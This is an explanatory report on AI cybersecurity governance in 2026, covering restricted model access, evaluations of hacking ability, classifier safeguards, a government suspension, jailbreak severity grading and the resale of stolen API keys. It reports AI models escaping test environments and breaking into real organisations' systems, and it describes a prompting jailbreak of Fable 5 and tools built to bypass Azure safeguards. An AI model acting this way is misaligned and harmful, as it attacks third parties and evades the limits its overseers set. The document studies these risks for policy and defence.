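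### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic considered high- or critical-severity, according to the update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

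Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated.

Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of these projects, who had fixed 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic said serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, which presumably excludes bugs that were still unpatched.

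The backlog was much larger by November, seven months after Glasswing began. Anthropic (2026) had by then reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Even if maintainers had written all of those patches since April, that would be only about 90 a month, and at that pace the rest would take roughly four years. This estimate is crude because maintainers will never need to fix everything in the November count, which includes minor flaws, findings from other Claude models and some reports that nobody had checked.

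Companies that could assign their own staff patched faster. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. The head start was therefore most useful to organisations that found flaws in software they controlled. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP expected that, in the near term, attackers would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

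### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview a set of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded at 73% of the expert tasks, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

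These tasks test skills separately, while a real attack requires many steps in sequence, so the institute also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

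The simulation was easier than many real networks. It had no security staff looking for intruders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but did not conclude that it could defeat good defences. The success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

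Mythos Preview initially failed at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test was a poor measure of its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute later tested the version that Glasswing partners had received, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

### What a larger inference budget buys

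The institute allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. Models completed more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. A model's hacking ability therefore depends partly on how many tokens it can use, so a provider cannot establish it with a single measurement before release. A customer who pays for a longer run may get further with the same model.

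Anthropic set prices for Glasswing partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. If three attempts in ten succeed, one complete takeover takes about 3.3 attempts on average and costs roughly $8,000 to $42,000. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one takeover.

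Token limits can therefore reduce what an attacker achieves as well as how many attacks they run. But these sums are small compared with the ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in the 2025 extortion campaign, so price alone would not deter a serious criminal. Attackers can also get around per-account limits by using several accounts. Failed attempts are riskier for an attacker in a real network than in the simulation, because each gives the defenders another chance to notice.

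### How far ahead was it?

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can develop exploits. On the combined results, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

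Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable. Epoch AI traced the disagreement to some tests that had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others that were too easy for both models to show a difference. Newer, harder tests of exploit development showed a large gap.

If progress continued on trend, a leading model would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. This roughly indicates how long Anthropic could expect to stay ahead of other major developers, and it agrees fairly well with the company's own estimate of 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models would probably take longer to catch up.

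Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities. After its release, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also given organisations a lot of money to search with, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but recognising a flaw can be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

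The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools. However, people had audited curl so thoroughly that there may have been little left to find, and Mozilla's experience was very different. Epoch AI concluded that the clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save human reviewers time.

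Public models could already find many flaws, so organisations outside Glasswing could start repairs without Mythos Preview. Withholding the model mainly kept its ability to write exploits from the public. Attackers need that ability more than most defenders do, although defenders also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

### Identity checks beyond Glasswing

Anthropic also began checking the identities of ordinary users in April 2026. By late May it had a separate Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed some safeguards for security professionals using its public models. In October it expanded the program to three levels, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements.

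Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. They need a physical government ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and allows up to 75 users. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Glasswing members move to this level.

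An identity document confirms a person's name but not their intentions, so the extra evidence matters more for dangerous work. Anthropic also requires approved organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even at the lowest level. It records what approved users do, although some organisations are exempt. It bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level.

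### Who gets to be a defender

The most obvious objection to Glasswing was that it helped large companies first, when a small hospital or a lone maintainer faces the same attackers as Microsoft and has fewer people to respond. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 to Glasswing, at most 0.2% of that number.

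Anthropic's choice of partners partly addresses this, because a repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it, though it does not fix a hospital's own badly configured servers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI included a broader range of users from the start, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named open-source teams and independent researchers among the first participants. By autumn the positions had partly reversed, as Anthropic let verified individuals use its Mythos models with fewer restrictions for defensive work, while OpenAI reserved such access to GPT-6.2 Astra for organisations.

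A related objection is that private companies decide whom to trust. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Access can give a security firm an advantage over its competitors, and a rejected firm has no independent body to appeal to. In April, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria such as identity checks. But its terms also let it judge how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, which is hard to measure objectively. Anthropic's detailed list of evidence is easier to check, but the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

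Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. This resembles the neutral board researchers proposed in 2021 for staged releases. Involving the US government in the highest level of vetting takes some of the decision away from the company but may not reassure foreign applicants.

### After admission

Vetting also does little to show whether a customer will use the model safely. Kale (2026) argued in *The waitlist is not the control* that a business is not ready for such a model just because a vendor has admitted it. An honest security team can give an agent too much access or forget to tell it which systems are off limits. With fewer safeguards at the provider, the resulting mistake is less likely to be stopped.

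Accidents at the AI companies soon showed that this risk was real. In July Anthropic reviewed its security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. No vetting programme would have excluded these operators, because they had built the models and knew more about them than any customer.

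OpenAI later recreated the conditions of its accident without its normal safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. The company also urged approved customers to isolate their agents, specify which systems the agents may access, and use a separate review step that can block risky actions. Customers are responsible for most of these precautions, so the provider often can't see whether they are in place.

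### The unauthorised users

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day it was announced. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), it got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

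The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the users had used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. But Anthropic had considered it too dangerous to release, and outsiders were still using it two weeks later. Vetting about 50 organisations did not protect against a contractor who already had access.

The leak was less serious than the 2023 LLaMA leak because the group could use the model but, as far as anyone reported, did not have its weights. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access and examine any records it had kept. But a criminal group with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for unfixed flaws.

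## June 2026 onward: Fable 5 is released, suspended and restored

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it had no safeguards it considered strong enough for such a model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to all its customers. Three days later Anthropic switched the model off worldwide in response to a US government order, and customers regained access on 1 July.

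### One model under two names

Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, has safety classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. At first, only organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview, such as the members of Project Glasswing, could use Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

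With this design, Anthropic took the risk that a jailbreak of a public model would give anyone hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview, a risk it had avoided in April.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. An agent that a refusal might have stopped can therefore continue its task, though less capably. This fallback prevents only the harm that Fable 5 could do but Opus 4.8 could not.

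In early use, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, counting both correct and mistaken switches. This is an average over all customers. A business that used Fable 5 to write letters might never see a fallback, while a security team might see several a day.

### What the classifiers were meant to catch

In early July Anthropic published its rules for cybersecurity requests, which fall into four categories.

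| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
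| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or captured malware | Allow |

The second category covers most of a penetration tester's job. Anthropic planned to block these requests until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew were legitimate.

Whether a search for flaws counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other companies' models can do, because Fable 5 is allowed to find only flaws that widely available models can also find. The classifier therefore has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, often before anyone has found it, and the correct classification changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

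Anthropic used a much broader rule for biology and chemistry. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 at first sent most requests in both subjects to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models had become better at real scientific work, and it worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was of a type used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, though they had not been trained for the task.

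A narrower rule is hard to write because medical research often involves dangerous substances. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Someone asking about such a toxin may want to treat patients or to poison people.

The third group of classifiers looks for attempts at distillation, because a competitor could release the resulting copy without adequate safeguards.

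### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose 10,000 requests about security include 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a narrow margin might catch 90 of the harmful requests and block 200 harmless ones, while one with a wide margin might catch 99 and block 1,500. The wide margin would block about 144 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught.

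The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes requests look slightly safer than they are, most of the requests that get through are ones Anthropic was blocking only as a precaution. To give access to something dangerous, a jailbreak has to make a request look much safer than it is.

Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Test scores for the next versions of Mythos and Fable, from September, show the effect on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. They are the same model, but when Fable's safeguards intervened in Anthropic's tests, a weaker model usually completed the task. Some of the five-point gap may be chance. The gap may also have been wider when Fable 5 launched, because Anthropic had narrowed the safeguards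 by September.

Anthropic could instead have held the model back until the classifiers were more precise. It estimated that waiting for the biology classifiers alone would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

### Testing before launch

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the cybersecurity classifiers in a bounty programme and found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if attackers needed 333 hours on average to find one, testers would still find none in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours within a week.

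Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the tester used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Tests on long tasks are more relevant to agents, which make many requests in a row. Outside specialists who tried long tasks found no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

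Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect the attempt before anyone used one widely. To detect attempts, it began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including requests that came through other companies' platforms. It promised to log every time its staff looked at the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The rule affected businesses whose agreements had let them use Claude without Anthropic storing anything, and Anthropic acknowledged that the rule hurt it with customers.

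### Nineteen days without Fable

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report within days of the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security but did not explain the concern in detail.

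The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Nationality is especially hard to check when the user is an agent, because the account behind it may serve employees or customers from dozens of countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the directive could apply to any internal tool or agent that passed a foreign employee's request to either model. Some programs switch to a provider's newest model automatically, so a company might not know it was using Fable 5. The firm described the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

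On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

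### Was the finding serious?

The government never published a full argument for the shutdown, but said it was worried that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's dangerous abilities would follow very soon.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It said the method was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also argued that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall.

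The company then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it because most of the models were on public sale.

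These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything dangerous, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done, because a method that reveals easy flaws might also reveal harder ones. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models, but that claim rests on what people had tried by then. Anthropic also called the results routine defensive work, although its own rules class exploit writing as high-risk. The safeguards had failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the output was harmless.

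The government and Anthropic were therefore partly arguing about different jailbreaks. Anthropic showed that the known one had done no harm, while officials worried about the next one. A worldwide shutdown was a drastic response to that worry, since Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would happen and no tester had found a universal one. If the possibility of a worse jailbreak justifies suspending a model, it is hard to see which powerful model could stay on the market.

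Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10% if the chance is 0.1%. Anthropic said that whatever got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Dozens of blocked attempts from one account should also attract attention. The new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

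Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not consider the original safeguards inadequate.

Anthropic changed its rules again in September, allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 but not to write exploits. Users could now do most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do in June, and with a stronger model.

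### Grading jailbreaks

During the dispute there was no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

1. **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
2. **Breadth**: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
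3. **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

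Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before that date would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

Amazon's technique would probably score zero for the same reason, since much weaker models produced the same results. The finding that led the government to suspend Fable 5 for all users would then have been rated informational. That rating may well be right, but the company whose model was suspended wrote the first draft of the scale, so an independent body would be better placed to do the scoring.

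Scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools also has the same weakness as the marginal-risk test for open models, because each new jailbreak may score low even as attacks become more common.

Anthropic set up a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which does not pay for reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* described the programme as unusually open, because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may share their findings with other affected companies. It recommended a similar programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and noted that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

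### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order setting out a gentler way for the government to examine powerful models. He had planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and a 90-day review would have used up about three of those months.

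Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe the process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
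4. The developer then releases it first to "trusted partners", whom it selects in collaboration with the government.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design this framework, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could work together to find vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Taking part is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

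Companies still have reasons to volunteer. Levi and colleagues thought that those who stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order, although formally voluntary, creates a substantial government system for reviewing models.

The directive against Fable 5 came seven weeks before the framework was due and relied on a different power, export control. It gave developers a much stronger reason to cooperate, because the government had forced a company to withdraw a released model. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is close to the kind of approval the order had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

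Anthropic has since worked with the government much as the order envisaged. When it announced Fable 5's return, it promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, join the clearinghouse and provide computing power for government tests. By September it had worked with the government to develop its access programme for biologists, and was consulting officials about which US and foreign organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

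These arrangements let the government influence who gets the strongest models, but they are mostly agreements between officials and one company. The public cannot see the classified tests, and a developer that declines to take part does not have to wait for the results.

### Dependence on decisions in Washington

The June directive made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British users were covered like all other foreign nationals. A hospital in France or a software company in India that had built its agents around Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in. Both could switch to Opus 4.8, which limited the immediate damage. The damage would have been much greater if the directive had covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of several American companies.

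The return of access also favoured Americans, as US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Yet Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, and a power company outside the US faces the same attackers. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to US organisations at first. A vaccine researcher at a German university could use Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 sent requests about professional biology to a weaker model.

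Excluding people by nationality can also weaken the safeguards. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the directive applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, so some of the people best able to study the reported jailbreak could have lost access to the model. Outside researchers abroad could not look for similar weaknesses during the suspension.

The obvious precaution for other governments is to avoid relying on a single American provider. They can build their own models, which is expensive, or use open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. A suspension intended to prevent misuse may therefore push users towards models that are harder to control, since open-weight models can't be switched off to stop a criminal either.

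The episode also further concentrated power over these models. Axios had called AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. After June, the companies shared that power with the executive branch, which had other disputes with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made the threat of another shutdown more damaging.

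No public evidence shows that the directive was a punishment for those disputes. But the government had published neither its evidence nor a standard for suspending a model, so outsiders had no good way to rule that out.

### A lawful power to block releases

There is still a good case for letting a government stop a release. An AI company earns money from releasing a model and suffers only part of the harm if criminals use it to attack a hospital. The government may also have intelligence about attackers that the company lacks. A suspension can take effect very quickly when the provider keeps the model's weights to itself. Anthropic cut off its customers on the day it received the directive.

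Anthropic itself supports such a power if it is part of a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company objected that the June directive had none of these qualities. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, similarly wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He also pointed out that the office that stopped Fable was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China.

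Export control was poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban on foreign users would have left much of the danger in place even if Anthropic had been able to enforce it. Fable 5 could already send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so the government could have asked Anthropic to do this with all cybersecurity requests while officials investigated. This narrower restriction would have let people keep using the model for work such as accounting or translation.

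A law could require the government to show its evidence to the developer and have an independent laboratory check whether weaker models can do the same thing. Anthropic had made a first comparison of this kind by the evening it received the directive in June. A full hearing might take too long if attackers were already using a jailbreak against a power grid, so the law could also allow an emergency suspension that expires after a few days unless a court or regulator renews it.

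Such a law would make American decisions more predictable for users in other countries, but those users would still have no say in them. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, while the UK's institute tests models before release by voluntary agreement. Neither would oblige the United States to keep an American model available abroad.

### Terms for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

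Anthropic narrowed Fable's safeguards in several steps after July. On 7 August it announced a new classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing ordinary questions about health and education. In September, Claude Code users had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic now allowed searches for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day retention rule in September. It announced a system in which large customers keep the records on cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any retention. This addresses their privacy concerns, but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if someone inside one of these companies misuses the model.

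Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Combined with the earlier reductions, these figures suggest that Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did in the summer, and about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

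| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | All customers | Users approved through the Cyber or Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Cybersecurity | Blocks high-risk work such as penetration testing and exploit writing; Opus 4.8 answers instead | Fewer restrictions for approved security work |
| Biology | Blocks most research tasks; Opus 5 answers instead | Fewer restrictions for approved life-science work |
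| Price per million tokens | $8 input, $40 output | $8 input, $40 output |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining a verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed.

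## 2025 to 2026: stolen accounts, resold access and distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI apply every access restriction to an account, and neither company can see who is using the account. People whom a provider meant to exclude have reached its models in three ways. Some steal a legitimate customer's password or API key. Others buy access from a reseller who opened accounts under false or borrowed names. A rival AI company can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The new model has some of the original's abilities, and people can use it without the original provider's permission.

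### Stolen keys

According to teiss, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were misusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected keys that customers had accidentally exposed in public, wrote software to get around the service's safeguards, and sold access along with instructions. Many buyers wanted sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It also accuses seven users, three of whom had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. A safety classifier would have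 found nothing to flag in those three users' requests, because the only thing wrong with them was the use of someone else's key.

A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Members then began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and one email described a resale service with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft took the quarrelling as a sign that the lawsuit had worked, and later wrote in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* that it had cut off the group's revenue. But Microsoft gave no figures for how far the abuse fell. It also has a service to protect, and no court had tested the allegations in its complaint.

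By 2026 attackers were running agents on stolen AI keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters found AI keys while breaking into companies, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and media outlets using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed.

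An attacker with a stolen key gets free computing, which the provider bills to the owner and records under the owner's name. The attacker also gets any permissions the owner earned, without facing the identity check. Three weeks is a long time to have such access, considering that the extortionist of August 2025 hit at least 17 organisations in about a month.

Anthropic stressed that the attackers took all these keys from customers' systems, not its own. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft described the same pattern. Neither company could have prevented the thefts just by securing its own computers.

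### The resale market

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, where many programmers want it. Resellers there run "transfer stations", servers abroad that pass a customer's requests to Claude as if they came from an ordinary account. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, studied this market through public posts and informal conversations. The buyers included professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, so most of the traffic was probably harmless. Few businesses ran the whole operation; some sold accounts, while others supplied phone numbers or handled payments. A reseller who lost accounts could buy more from the same suppliers.

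Prices were 70 to 90% below Anthropic's own. Resellers could charge so little partly because they used free sign-up credits and divided flat-rate subscriptions among many customers. Some accounts were paid for with stolen credit cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many. Other resellers cheated by passing requests to a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by Germany's CISPA research centre, in which a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model.

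Resellers can also keep their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these sales, but she could not verify this. Anthropic later reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors.

In August 2026 Okta, a company that sells login systems, published its own study. It found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging apps, which it considered a fraction of the market. One charged 5 to 15% of the official price. Its operators had left open to the public a status page listing 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta also examined sign-ups at a company that offered free trials of an AI video tool. Between June 2023 and July 2026, probable bots made more than 105,000 attempts to register from 251 network addresses,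 or about 420 per address.

Okta profits when companies worry about fake accounts, and the user counts came from the resellers' own software. But Okta's description of how resellers get cheap access agrees with Qian's and with a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard, which Willison (2026) summarised. None of the three measured the whole market.

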